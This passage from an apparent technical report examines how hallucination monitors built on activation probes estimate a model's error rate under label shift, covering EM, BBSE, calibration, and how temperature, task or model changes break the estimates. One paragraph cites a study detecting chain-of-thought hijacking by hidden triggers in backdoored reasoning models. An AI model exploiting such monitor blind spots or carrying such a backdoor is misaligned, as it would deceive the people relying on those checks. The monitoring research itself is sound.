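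Bias-corrected temperature scaling, which Alexandari and colleagues recommend, adds a constant for each class. With two classes it becomes

corrected score = σ(z/T + b)

This is Platt scaling, an older method that fits a logistic curve to the scores. With T = 1 and b = −1.79, it turns monitor B into monitor A, and EM then returns the correct rates of 20% and 5%. The medical probes of Mishra and colleagues still had an average calibration error of 0.135 after such a refit, which could bias EM.

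This step uses labels from the source setting, where the team usually has some already. In the full procedure, the team fits T and b on labelled source answers that the monitor was not trained on, averages the corrected scores of those answers to get πₛ, and then runs EM on the new scores.

Alexandari and colleagues tested the procedure on image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they resampled the test images to change the class shares, then compared EM with the version of BBSE that averages probabilities. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated class ratios, in thousandths, for the strongest shifts, with 2,000 images for calibration and 2,000 for testing.

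| Calibration | EM | BBSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 3.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.4 | 2.9 |

Without calibration, EM's error was three times BBSE's, and temperature scaling barely reduced it. With the bias correction, EM's error fell to about an eighth of BBSE's. BBSE's error hardly changed, because BBSE doesn't rely on calibrated probabilities.

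EM was not the most accurate method in every test. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, with mild shifts and 10,000 labelled images, the cautious variant of BBSE by Azizzadenesheli and colleagues was slightly more accurate than EM, even after bias correction.

In another of their experiments, using the wrong source rate made a classifier much less accurate. The classifier graded photographs of the retina on a five-step scale of diabetic eye disease. In the source data, 73% of the eyes were healthy, and Alexandari and colleagues changed this share to 50% or 90%. After temperature scaling alone, EM with source shares counted from the labels reduced the classifier's accuracy by 65 to 92 percentage points. With source shares taken from the average predictions, EM raised accuracy by about 2 points. With the bias correction, it raised accuracy by about 4 points, whichever way they set the source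 shares.

Choosing a calibration method by its expected calibration error (ECE) can be misleading. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling and its bias-corrected version had almost the same ECE but led to very different estimates. The negative log-likelihood (the average of −log(p), where p is the probability given to the true class) better predicted which method would help EM. One reason is that the ECE in these tests was computed only for the most probable class.

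### Where the advantage over the adjusted count comes from

Garg and colleagues show that EM and BBSE are two versions of one method. Both replace each answer with a summary whose distribution within each class is known from the source data. They then find the class shares that make the mixture of these distributions match the summaries in the target setting. BBSE uses the predicted class as its summary and solves a set of linear equations, while EM uses the full vector of probabilities and maximises the likelihood.

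The choice between equations and likelihood matters little. In experiments by Garg and colleagues on artificial data and two sets of images, EM was about as accurate as BBSE when they gave it only the information in the confusion matrix. For a monitor that only raises alarms, the two methods give the same estimate as long as the adjusted count lies between 0 and 1. With one alarm share and one unknown base rate, the likelihood is highest at the base rate where the expected alarm share equals the observed one, and the adjusted count solves for that same base rate.

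With finer calibrated scores, EM's squared error was between a half and a tenth of BBSE's, depending on the size of the shift. EM's advantage therefore comes from information that the confusion matrix leaves out.

In the worked example, if the team raises an alarm for the high group only, the adjusted count from 1,000 answers has a standard error of 2.2 points at a base rate of 20%. EM on the three groups is only slightly more precise, with a standard error of 2.1 points. The gain is larger if the monitor can split the high group into one part that holds 40% of all false answers and 1% of the correct ones, and another that holds 30% and 9%. The standard error of EM then falls to 1.9 points, while the adjusted count with the same alarms stays at 2.2 points and would need 28% more answers to match EM. These figures assume that the team knows exactly what share of each class falls in each group.

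Garg and colleagues also prove that EM converges to the true class shares as the number of target examples grows, under two conditions. The classifier must be calibrated on the source data, and its confusion matrix, computed with average probabilities instead of predicted classes, must be invertible. For a two-class monitor, the second condition means that false and correct answers must have different average scores.

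When calibration is imperfect, the bound on the estimation error has two parts. The first comes from having only n target answers and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The second is proportional to the calibration error and doesn't shrink as more target answers arrive, so a team with a badly calibrated monitor would get a stable but wrong estimate of the error rate even from a million unlabelled answers. Both parts are larger when the scores separate the classes poorly.

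Finer scores also have a drawback in practice, because the error rate in each group has to be estimated from labelled answers, and more groups leave fewer labels for each. In a simulation, each increase in the number of groups made the estimate more accurate, but there the true probabilities were known.

Another method, from Igiraneza and colleagues, uses several groups without treating the scores as probabilities. It measures the share of labelled false answers and of labelled correct answers that falls into each group, and estimates these shares together with the base rate. Monitor B would cause no trouble, because the method uses its scores only to sort answers into groups. The method also gives an interval for the base rate that reflects the limited number of labels. In tests on simulated data, virus sequences and product reviews, these intervals were narrower than those of earlier methods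 when the classifier separated the classes well and the labelled sample was large compared with the unlabelled one.

Teams that run monitors usually have few labelled answers and many unlabelled ones. Chow (2022), in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, constructs an estimator best suited to this case. Chow proves that in large samples it has the smallest possible variance in a family of estimators that includes the adjusted count and EM. In experiments, the improvement was largest when unlabelled examples far outnumbered labelled ones.

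### A method that updates after every answer

EM is so sensitive to calibration because it averages probabilities over the whole sample. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (April 2026), Zhang, Batista and Kanhere proposed LEIP, a method that counts predicted classes instead. It first counts the predictions for the examples on which the classifier is most confident. It then goes through the others in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each one using the class shares counted so far, and adds the resulting prediction to the count. Finally, it corrects all the examples using the final class shares and counts them again.

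LEIP had less than half the squared error of EM on CIFAR-10 with bias-corrected scores, 2,500 labelled images and moderate shifts. Under strong shifts, a method based on the confusion matrix was usually better than both LEIP and EM when the scores were uncalibrated or calibrated with temperature scaling alone.

LEIP assumes that the classifier is fairly accurate and confident about most examples. This assumption fits image classifiers better than hallucination monitors, which often give many answers intermediate probabilities. In the worked example, LEIP would count the whole high group as false and return 22% instead of 20%. If the true rate were 5%, it would return 13%. Most of the high group would then be correct answers, but LEIP would still count them all as false because the group's corrected probability would be just above one half.

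### Good base rates and good probabilities for single answers

EM produces a base rate and a corrected probability for every answer, and it can estimate the base rate well without improving the probabilities. *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment* (Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani, 2020) points out that the method's inventors wanted better probabilities and regarded the class shares as a by-product. Later researchers mostly used it to estimate class shares, and it became one of the best methods for that. But in work on reviewing large document collections, where the cost of each decision depends on the probabilities, it had brought no measurable improvement.

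Esuli and colleagues therefore evaluated the class shares and the probabilities separately on a large collection of texts, with several kinds of classifier and different amounts of shift. EM improved both when there were very few classes and the classifier was calibrated. With more classes or uncalibrated classifiers, it converged more slowly or not at all, and often made both worse. A hallucination monitor usually has only two classes, so the main concern is whether it is calibrated.

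One reason the two results differ is that EM stops when the average of the corrected probabilities equals the estimated base rate. Calibrated probabilities always meet this condition, but many miscalibrated ones do too. For example, the overconfident monitor from the earlier table has scores that average exactly 50% in the source setting, which is the true base rate, even though it gives a score of 0.05 to a group in which 12.5% of the answers are false.

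Better probabilities can also lead to decisions that look worse. When Zhang, Batista and Kanhere corrected their classifiers for very strong shifts, accuracy rose slightly, but the average recall over all classes fell. This is to be expected when a class becomes rare, because the correction lowers its probabilities and fewer of its members then pass a threshold of 0.5. For a monitor, the remedy is to set the threshold according to how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm, as described earlier.

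The way a team chooses its labelled examples also affects whether EM works. Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022), in *Active learning and the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm*, trained classifiers on documents that an algorithm had picked for labelling, either because they were probably relevant or because their classification was uncertain. EM failed to improve the probabilities because of how the picked documents were distributed, not because of the amount of prior shift. A team that labels mainly the answers its monitor flags could run into the same problem, because flagged answers are not a random sample of either class.

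EM also needs a batch of answers, so it cannot correct a single new answer. Esuli and colleagues note that users have to run it again for every new set. Once a team has an estimate, it can apply the odds correction to each answer as it arrives, but only while the base rate stays the same. If a batch mixes two settings, such as easy questions in the morning and hard ones in the evening, EM returns their overall rate, and the corrected probabilities will be too high for one setting and too low for the other.

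### A test on language-model classifiers

The closest test to a hallucination monitor is in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, October 2026). It covers models that return a probability for each option on a list the user supplies, instead of writing text. The main one was Jev, a commercial model, which had to identify what users of a voice or chat assistant wanted (two datasets), the mood of financial news, hate speech, and the type of a question.

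Jev had no known training data for these tasks, so there was no source base rate to enter. Iqbal and colleagues instead used its average prediction on a development set, which can be computed without labels, and called this the implicit prior. For a miscalibrated model, this average can differ from the implicit prior in the sense used above, as it does for monitor B (46% and 60%).

They then resampled the test data to create 50 shifts in the class shares, and averaged the ECE over these shifts with and without EM. EM reduced the average ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and by 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where Jev was initially worst calibrated. The effect was not statistically significant on the other three datasets. With five other sets of 50 shifts, the reduction was between 1.7 and 2.5 points on both financial news and hate speech, so the 2.7 points may be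 partly due to chance.

These gains are small compared with the errors that remained.

| Dataset and correction | ECE under shift |
|---|---|
| Hate speech, no correction | 0.271 |
| Hate speech, EM with the average prediction | 0.254 |
| Hate speech, bias-corrected temperature scaling, then EM | 0.071 |
| Financial news, no correction | 0.107 |
| Financial news, EM with the average prediction | 0.089 |
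| Financial news, EM with the true source shares | 0.172 |

The method in the third row needs labels from the source setting, and most of its advantage comes from correcting errors that Jev made before any shift. EM without labels corrects only for the shift. When Iqbal and colleagues resampled the data without changing the class shares, EM barely changed the ECE.

Monitor B behaves the same way. When its base rate falls from 20% to 5%, its ECE is 0.36. EM with the average score lowers this to 0.23, but the top group still gets a probability of 81%, although only 24% of its answers are false. Recalibrating on labelled source answers before running EM would lower the ECE to zero.

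The last row of the table shows the same mistake as monitor B's first row, but on real data. In the financial news, 59.5% of the items were neutral, but Jev gave that class an average probability of only 41%. EM started from the true class shares, treated this bias as a change in those shares, and made the probabilities worse than no correction. The same happened for all five models that Iqbal and colleagues tested without task-specific training, on both financial news and hate speech.

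EM also cannot change a probability of exactly zero at any base rate, because it only multiplies probabilities. Jev's probabilities are rounded to two decimals, and the true class had a probability of zero on 0.4% to 7% of the test examples, depending on the dataset. A team that stores its monitor's scores should therefore keep more decimals or store the logits.

The shift in this study came from resampling labelled examples, as it did in the image experiments. Resampling changes how many examples there are of each class but not what they look like, so EM's central assumption was guaranteed to hold. Iqbal and colleagues therefore call their results an optimistic case for prior correction. Changing the temperature, the task or the model may also change the scores that false answers get, and no resampling experiment can show how well EM works when that happens.

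## Whether the corrections hold when decoding settings change

The adjusted count and EM both assume prior shift, which may not hold when the temperature changes. If the probe reads only the prompt, the assumption fails completely, and both methods return the old error rate whatever the new one is. If the probe reads the answer, the error in the estimated rate is probably small when the change adds only a few wrong answers, but no published study seems to have measured it directly.

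### A prompt-reading probe gets the same input at every temperature

Temperature doesn't affect the prompt's hidden states, so a frozen probe that reads them gives each prompt the same score at every temperature. If users keep sending the same mix of questions, the distribution of scores doesn't change, so the average score and the share of alarms don't either. Any method that uses only these scores will therefore give the same estimate of the error rate as before, even if the error rate has doubled.

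Suppose a monitor flags 224 of 1,000 prompts, and a higher temperature raises the number of wrong answers from 200 to 400. This example uses an invented split of the extra errors between flagged and unflagged prompts.

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged prompts | 224 | 224 |
| Wrong answers among them | 144 | 180 |
| Unflagged prompts | 776 | 776 |
| Wrong answers among them | 56 | 220 |
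| True error rate | 20% | 40% |
| True-positive rate | 72% | 45% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 7% |
| Adjusted count with the old rates | 20% | 20% |

The true-positive and false-positive rates had to change. The share of prompts with score s is

m(s) = π·f₁(s) + (1 − π)·f₀(s)

where f₁ and f₀ are again the score distributions of false and correct answers. If the base rate moves from π to π′ while m, f₁ and f₀ all stay the same, subtracting the two versions of the equation gives

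(π′ − π)·(f₁(s) − f₀(s)) = 0

If the prior-shift assumption held, f₁ and f₀ would have to be equal at every score, since π′ differs from π, and the probe would carry no information. So for any useful prompt-reading probe, a change in the error rate caused by temperature alone breaks the assumption. This is concept shift, because the scores stay the same while the chance that an answer with a given score is false changes. Comparing alarm shares before and after does not reveal the change, since they are identical.

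This follows from the definitions, but no published work seems to state it. The closest is *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), which trains linear probes on prompts to predict whether a model will solve mathematics and coding problems. It defines a prompt's success rate for a particular decoding policy and trains a separate probe for each policy. One policy was greedy decoding, and another sampled five answers and kept the most frequent one. Switching from the first to the second reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's error rate on the same mathematics prompts from 47.5% to 41.7%. A frozen probe trained for greedy decoding would have made the same predictions under both policies, so its output would not have reflected the change.

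Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that their probes' ranking stayed stable across sampling temperatures. This does not contradict the argument, because a probe can keep ranking hard questions above easy ones while the error rate at each score rises.

There are two exceptions. First, in a conversation, the prompt for the second answer includes the first answer, so the temperature affects that prompt's hidden states from the second turn on. Second, some settings change the prompt itself. Switching on a thinking mode, for example, usually alters the template around the user's question, so the probe gets a different input. The scores may then change, but there is no reason to expect them to change by the amount needed to stay calibrated.

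### Errors of missing knowledge and sampling slips

Changing the temperature can change the scores from a probe that reads the model's answer, but only by changing which answers the model gives. The same answer to the same prompt gets the same score at any temperature.

At a temperature near zero, most errors come from missing or wrong knowledge. Sampling at a higher temperature adds slips, where the most probable answer is right but the software draws another one. This changes the mix of errors, which biases the adjusted count if the monitor catches slips more or less often than other errors.

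In this example, a monitor has a true-positive rate of 72% and a false-positive rate of 10% in the source setting. In the target setting, 20% of the answers are false, and half of these errors are slips. The monitor still catches 72% of the other errors. The table's catch rates for slips are hypothetical.

| Share of slips caught | New true-positive rate | Alarm share | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|
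| 40% | 56% | 19.2% | 14.8% |
| 72% | 72% | 22.4% | 20.0% |
| 90% | 81% | 24.2% | 22.9% |

If the monitor catches a share c of the slips, each slip that replaces a correct answer adds

(c − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

errors to the estimate, where the correct value would be 1. A slip counts as 0.48 errors if c is 40% and as 1.29 errors if c is 90%. If the monitor flags slips no more often than correct answers, they add nothing, and the estimate misses them all, as it does for a prompt-reading probe.

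In most published tests, changing the temperature moved the error rate by only a couple of percentage points. If a base rate of 20% rises to 22% because of slips alone, the adjusted count gives 21.0% with the low catch rate and 22.6% with the high one. Both estimates are within about one point of the true rate, which is less than the standard error of about two points from 1,000 unlabelled answers. The bias matters more for the few models whose error rate moves by eight or nine points. It also matters more to a team that wants to measure the effect of temperature, because the low catch rate would halve the estimated effect.

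A change in the scores of correct answers could cause larger errors. Sampling produces more unusual wording, and a probe trained on near-greedy text might flag correct answers because of it. If the false-positive rate rose from 10% to 13% and nothing else changed, the adjusted count would be 23.9% when the true rate is 20%, and 9.6% when it is 5%.

EM does not protect against this. In the earlier example with three score groups, the high, middle and low groups held 70%, 20% and 10% of the false answers. Suppose half of the errors are now slips, split 30%, 40% and 30% across the same groups. At a true rate of 20%, EM returns 14.1%, and an adjusted count based on the high group returns 13.3%. The middle group would contain 22% of all answers instead of the 20% it should contain at any base rate, but with 1,000 answers, chance could easily explain that difference.

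### Are slips easier or harder to catch?

Either outcome is plausible. The probe of Obeso and colleagues was trained on answers sampled at a temperature of 0.1, so its training data contained few slips. If it mainly detects the model's unfamiliarity with a subject, it will miss slips on familiar subjects. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that shows how this can happen. At each step, the detector measures how closely the hidden state points towards the model's most probable next token. When sampling draws a different token, the score still describes the most probable one. Liu and colleagues found that the method also performed well under sampling, but they measured ranking and did not separate slips from other errors.

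On the other hand, a model's hidden states may reflect that a token doesn't fit once it is part of the text. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. Linear probes on the hidden states distinguished the altered contexts from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. When they left one kind of mistake out of training, the AUROC for that kind was still above 0.91. A slip resembles a planted mistake, since both put a token into the text that the model did not favour. But the comparison is loose, because these probes were trained to find planted mistakes in arithmetic and a frozen hallucination probe was not.

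Resampling experiments help to show which errors are slips. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected questions that models answered wrongly under greedy decoding with an average token probability of at least 0.95. They then drew ten new answers to each of 1,000 such questions at several temperatures. The table shows how often the same wrong answer came back and how often the right one appeared.

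| Temperature | Mistral-7B: same error | Mistral-7B: right answer | Qwen3-8B: same error | Qwen3-8B: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 86.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

Even at a temperature of 1, the right answer rarely appeared, so most of the answers that changed were still wrong. A higher temperature therefore mostly leaves confident errors in place or replaces them with other errors, and it also adds slips, as the calculation above assumes.

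The fall to 44% is surprisingly steep for answers the model was so sure of. If a five-token answer has an average token probability of 0.95, the model should repeat it word for word at least 77% of the time at a temperature of 1. Either many of the answers were much longer, or the measure of persistence is stricter than it appears. Confident errors were only about a tenth of Mistral's wrong answers. The rest are probably less stable, so sampling may correct more of them.

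Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, tested whether errors are harder to detect when a model repeats them across samples. They sampled five answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and kept only the questions where the answers agreed in meaning. Two existing detectors based on hidden states each had a lower AUROC on this subset than on all questions in five of six comparisons. For example, the AUROC of one detector, EigenScore, fell from 0.68 to 0.60 for Llama-2-7B on SQuAD.

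If unstable errors are easier to catch, raising the temperature would increase the true-positive rate and make the adjusted count too high. The evidence is weak for activation probes, however, because neither detector is a trained probe, and keeping only the stable questions changed the correct answers as well as the false ones.

### Ranking at different temperatures

Under pure prior shift, a monitor's AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the two class-conditional score distributions. A change in AUROC larger than expected from sampling noise is therefore evidence against pure prior shift.

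Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) made this comparison almost directly in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*. Attention maps record how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. The researchers treated each map as a network of tokens, calculated numbers that describe its structure, and trained a logistic regression probe on them. For each of several temperatures, they repeatedly drew 1,000 false and 1,000 correct answers by Llama-3.1-8B to TriviaQA questions and trained new probes. The equal numbers kept the base rate the same at every temperature, yet AUROC still rose with temperature for every kind of probe they compared.

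If temperature had changed only the base rate, the balanced samples would have had the same make-up at every setting, and the new probes would have performed equally well. Their performance differed, so the attention maps of false answers, correct answers or both must have changed. The experiment can't show how a probe trained at one temperature would perform at another, because each temperature had its own probe.

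Binkowski and colleagues also tested their main method on six question sets at two temperatures, this time without balancing the classes. The table gives the AUROC for two of their models.

| Question set | Llama-3.1-8B, temperature 0.1 | Llama-3.1-8B, temperature 1.0 | Llama-3.2-3B, temperature 0.1 | Llama-3.2-3B, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.836 | 0.830 | 0.801 | 0.812 |
| HaluEval | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.857 | 0.828 |
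| NQ-Open | 0.793 | 0.827 | 0.779 | 0.693 |
| SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.757 |
| TriviaQA | 0.872 | 0.889 | 0.826 | 0.832 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.743 | 0.787 |

Probes trained at the higher temperature did worse in three of these twelve comparisons, including the one with the largest change in the table, although Binkowski and colleagues write that these probes did consistently better. Several of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance.

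The rise on TriviaQA, from 0.872 to 0.889, would add little error to an estimate of the base rate. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width and the false-positive rate stays at 10%, the rise corresponds to an increase in the true-positive rate from 63% to 67%. An adjusted count that used the old true-positive rate would give a base rate of 21.7% when the true base rate is 20%.

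Other studies disagree about whether detectors do worse at higher temperatures. In *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), every detector did better on reasoning texts from greedy decoding than on texts sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The gap was especially large for perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to its own tokens, and for confidence that the model stated in words. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) tested measures of uncertainty based on a model's token probabilities on 500 mathematics problems. As the temperature increased from 0.3 to 1.0, the AUROC of measures averaged over the answer rose steadily, while that of measures summed over the answer stayed between 0.78 and 0.84.

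In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) found that raising the temperature had opposite effects on the same type of classifier on two question sets. The classifier combines token probabilities with the disagreement between sampled answers, and doesn't use activations. On AmbigQA, which has ambiguous questions, its average AUROC fell from 0.70 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.46 at 1.2. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it rose from 0.63 to 0.71. Each set had only about 200 questions. Pawar and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature and the alarm threshold together.

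Roy and colleagues repeated their activation-probe experiments at a temperature of 0.7 and with top-p sampling at 0.9, and found qualitatively the same pattern over the first few answer tokens as under greedy decoding. This suggests that the signal still appears in the same place, but it does not show whether the rates at a fixed threshold change.

### Why a steady AUROC does not guarantee a steady threshold

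As monitors A and B showed, raising every score by the same amount in log odds leaves the AUROC unchanged but puts more answers, both correct and hallucinated, above the threshold.

Suppose the log-odds scores of false and correct answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags the usual 72% of false answers and 10% of correct ones. The AUROC is then 0.91. The table shows the effect of moving all scores by 0.3 standard deviations when the true error rate is 20%.

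| Change in all scores | AUROC | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Adjusted count with the old rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down by 0.3 | 0.91 | 61% | 6% | 11% |
| None | 0.91 | 72% | 10% | 20% |
| Up by 0.3 | 0.91 | 81% | 16% | 31% |

This bias is much larger than the one implied by the rise in AUROC on TriviaQA, and a team that monitored only AUROC would miss it. A change in AUROC means that the class-conditional distributions have changed, but they can also change while AUROC stays constant.

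Goel and colleagues' thinking-mode experiment shows another way a steady AUROC can mislead. They ran Qwen3-4B with thinking off and on. The best probe's AUROC went from 0.990 to 0.989 when the probe read the last token, and from 0.993 to 0.989 when it read an average over all tokens. But the share of correct final answers fell from 29.1% to 12.8% on unaltered problems, and from 27.9% to 1.2% when the context contained a planted mistake.

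The probes read the prompt and looked for planted mistakes, whose number the researchers had fixed, so these figures don't show that a hallucination monitor keeps working while the error rate rises. The same probes were no better than guessing at predicting which planted mistakes would lead to a wrong final answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. An adjusted count based on these probes would estimate the share of altered contexts, which was the same in both modes, and would miss the fall in accuracy.

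The fall is odd because thinking usually helps with arithmetic. Answers in thinking mode to problems with planted mistakes averaged only about 90 tokens, so a length limit may have cut many of them short. The researchers also chose the best layer separately for each mode, so the result doesn't show how a frozen probe would perform.

More reasoning can also weaken the ranking. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 86.6% at the lowest level to 92.0% at the highest, while the AUROC of linear probes on the prompt fell from 0.78 to 0.64. New probes were trained for each level, so retraining did not prevent the decline. A small neural network did better at the highest level, with an AUROC of 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the information is still there but harder for a linear probe to extract.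 A monitor calibrated at the lowest level should not be expected to keep its rates at the highest.

### Reusing old labels at a new temperature

Unlike other changes, a temperature change alters the model's token probabilities in a way the team knows exactly, so the team can reweight labelled answers sampled at the old temperature. Each answer's weight is its probability at the new temperature divided by its probability at the old one.

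In the toy example from the start, the most probable token has a probability of 64% at a temperature of 1 and 45% at a temperature of 2. Suppose this token is the right answer and a team has labelled 100 answers sampled at the lower temperature, 64 of them correct. Each correct answer gets a weight of 45/64, so together they count as 45 answers. The estimated error rate at the higher temperature is therefore 55%, which is the true rate.

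This is ordinary importance sampling, and it needs no labels from the new setting. It would work even where a prompt-reading probe can't detect the change, because it uses the answers and their labels instead of the probe's scores. Weighting labelled answers the same way also gives the true-positive and false-positive rates at the new temperature. But the prompts must come from the same mix as before, and the old settings must have allowed every answer that the new ones allow. Labels from greedy decoding are useless here, since it gives only one answer per prompt. Long answers are also a problem, because each answer's weight is a product over all its tokens and a few answers can end up with nearly all the weight.

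### The missing experiment

No published study seems to freeze a hallucination probe and its threshold and then vary the temperature or top-p. The closest is *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which is about reasoning corrupted by a hidden trigger planted in the model rather than hallucination. It measures true-positive and false-positive rates at five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Detection stayed close to its greedy-decoding level up to a temperature of 1, and fell more clearly at 1.2 on one of two datasets. But the researchers recalibrated the detector at each temperature on 50 clean examples, so the results don't show how a threshold set at one temperature would perform at another.

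In a simple experiment for hallucination monitors, a team would train a probe at one temperature, choose a threshold on separate labelled answers, and keep both fixed. It would then run the same prompts at temperatures such as 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, label every answer, and report the true-positive and false-positive rates at each temperature. A second series would hold the temperature at 1 and vary top-p. Questions with short, known answers would make labelling easy, but the team should check a sample by hand at each setting in case the automatic labels become less accurate as the wording becomes more unusual.

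Using the same prompts throughout allows the two kinds of error to be separated. A wrong sampled answer is a slip if the greedy answer to the same question was right, and probably reflects missing knowledge if the greedy answer was also wrong. The share of each kind that raises an alarm would replace the hypothetical catch rates of 40% and 90%.

With 2,000 prompts and a base rate of 20%, each temperature would provide about 400 false and 1,600 correct answers. The standard error would be 2.2 percentage points for a true-positive rate of 72% and about 0.8 points for a false-positive rate of 10%. This sample is large enough to detect a fall in the true-positive rate from 72% to 56%. Detecting a one-point change in the false-positive rate would take about 7,000 correct answers at each temperature, or somewhat fewer if the team compares the answers prompt by prompt.

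The team should also compare the full score distributions within each class, because EM needs these distributions to stay the same, not just two rates. *MMD-Flagger* (2025) describes a suitable tool, although for a different purpose. It compares a model's outputs under different decoding settings using the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two samples. The outputs can be represented by their hidden states. Running such a test separately on the false and the correct answers would check the prior-shift assumption, whereas a test on all answers together would also react to a new base rate.

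Finally, the team should calculate the adjusted count and the EM estimate at each temperature without using the new labels, and compare both with the true error rate. Running a prompt-reading probe on the same data would provide a control, because its estimate should not change with temperature.

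## Whether the corrections hold when the task or the model changes

A new task changes the questions and a new model version changes the weights, while a new temperature changes neither. Either of the first two can shift a monitor's scores for reasons unrelated to whether the answers are true. On new tasks, probes often lose most of their ability to rank answers, and the adjusted count and EM then give estimates that have little to do with the error rate. When the model changes, frozen probes usually still work if the weights were only compressed, but fine-tuning often makes the probes less accurate. A repair that needs no labels works well for other kinds of monitor, but on a hallucination monitor it could hide a real change in the error rate.

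### How a new task moves the scores

A hidden state also reflects the topic, style and format of the text, because the model uses all of these to choose the next word. Training a probe on a single task doesn't teach it to ignore these features. If none of the training questions are about law, a feature that marks legal text stays constant, so putting weight on it doesn't increase the probe's training error. When the probe is then used on legal questions, the feature changes and shifts all their scores in the same direction.

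The toy probe from the first section has weights of 2 and −1. If legal text raises the first entry of every hidden state by 0.5 and the second by 0.2, every total rises by 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, which turns a score of 0.10 into 0.20 and 0.50 into 0.69. The AUROC stays the same, but both class-conditional distributions shift upward, so the true-positive and false-positive rates at a fixed threshold both rise.

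The direction that separates false from correct answers can also differ between tasks. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured this on three language models, which read correct and hallucinated answers from existing datasets instead of generating their own. For each dataset, they subtracted the average hidden state of the correct answers from that of the false ones. They then compared these directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine averaged 0.12 between datasets and was 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA that contained different categories of question.

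A probe does barely better than chance on a new dataset if the direction separating false from correct answers there has a cosine of 0.12 to the old one. Suppose the average scores of false and correct answers are 1.5 standard deviations apart in the old dataset, which is typical of these tests. If the two classes are equally far apart along the new direction, the probe picks up only 12% of that distance. With bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, its AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.55.

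### How well probes transfer in practice

Some probes transfer fairly well. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on long answers also worked on short quiz answers, but training on short answers was not enough for long ones. On long medical answers, their linear probes far outperformed measures of the model's uncertainty. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although the training labels covered only entities. The training data for the probes that reached AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.98 on TriviaQA included TriviaQA answers, so those scores are not evidence of transfer. All these results concern ranking, so they do not show that the rates at a fixed threshold carry over.

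*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. Earlier researchers had found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers were enough to predict whether its answer would be wrong. Vaddi and Vaddi trained classifiers to pick out such neurons on six tasks in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested each classifier on all six tasks. The table gives the average AUROC over the five models.

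| Training task | AUROC on the same task | Average AUROC on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Law | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Finance | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Science | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Moral judgement | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Code | 0.59 | 0.51 |

AUROC fell from 0.783 on the training task to 0.563 on the others. Some classifiers tended to give higher scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. In one model, for example, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgements. Chance may explain some of these extreme values, because the test sets contained only 26 to 264 answers. With 26 answers, half of them wrong, the AUROC of a classifier that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.12.

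The choice of tasks probably makes transfer look worse than it would be between ordinary question sets. The finance task was to classify the tone of sentences and the code task was to spot vulnerabilities, so wrong answers on these tasks are not hallucinations in the usual sense. If a model wrongly calls many neutral sentences positive, a classifier can predict its errors just by recognising neutral sentences, which does not help it predict errors on legal questions.

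Transfer was best between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.72. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both require structured reasoning. But both tasks were also multiple-choice, so the shared format may be the reason.

A probe can fail even on the task it was trained for. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets. Two supervised probes reached an AUROC of 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B on HaluBench, which has questions from several fields. On RAGTruth, where answers should follow supplied documents, the same two kinds of probe scored 0.46 and 0.47, even though they were trained on labelled RAGTruth answers.

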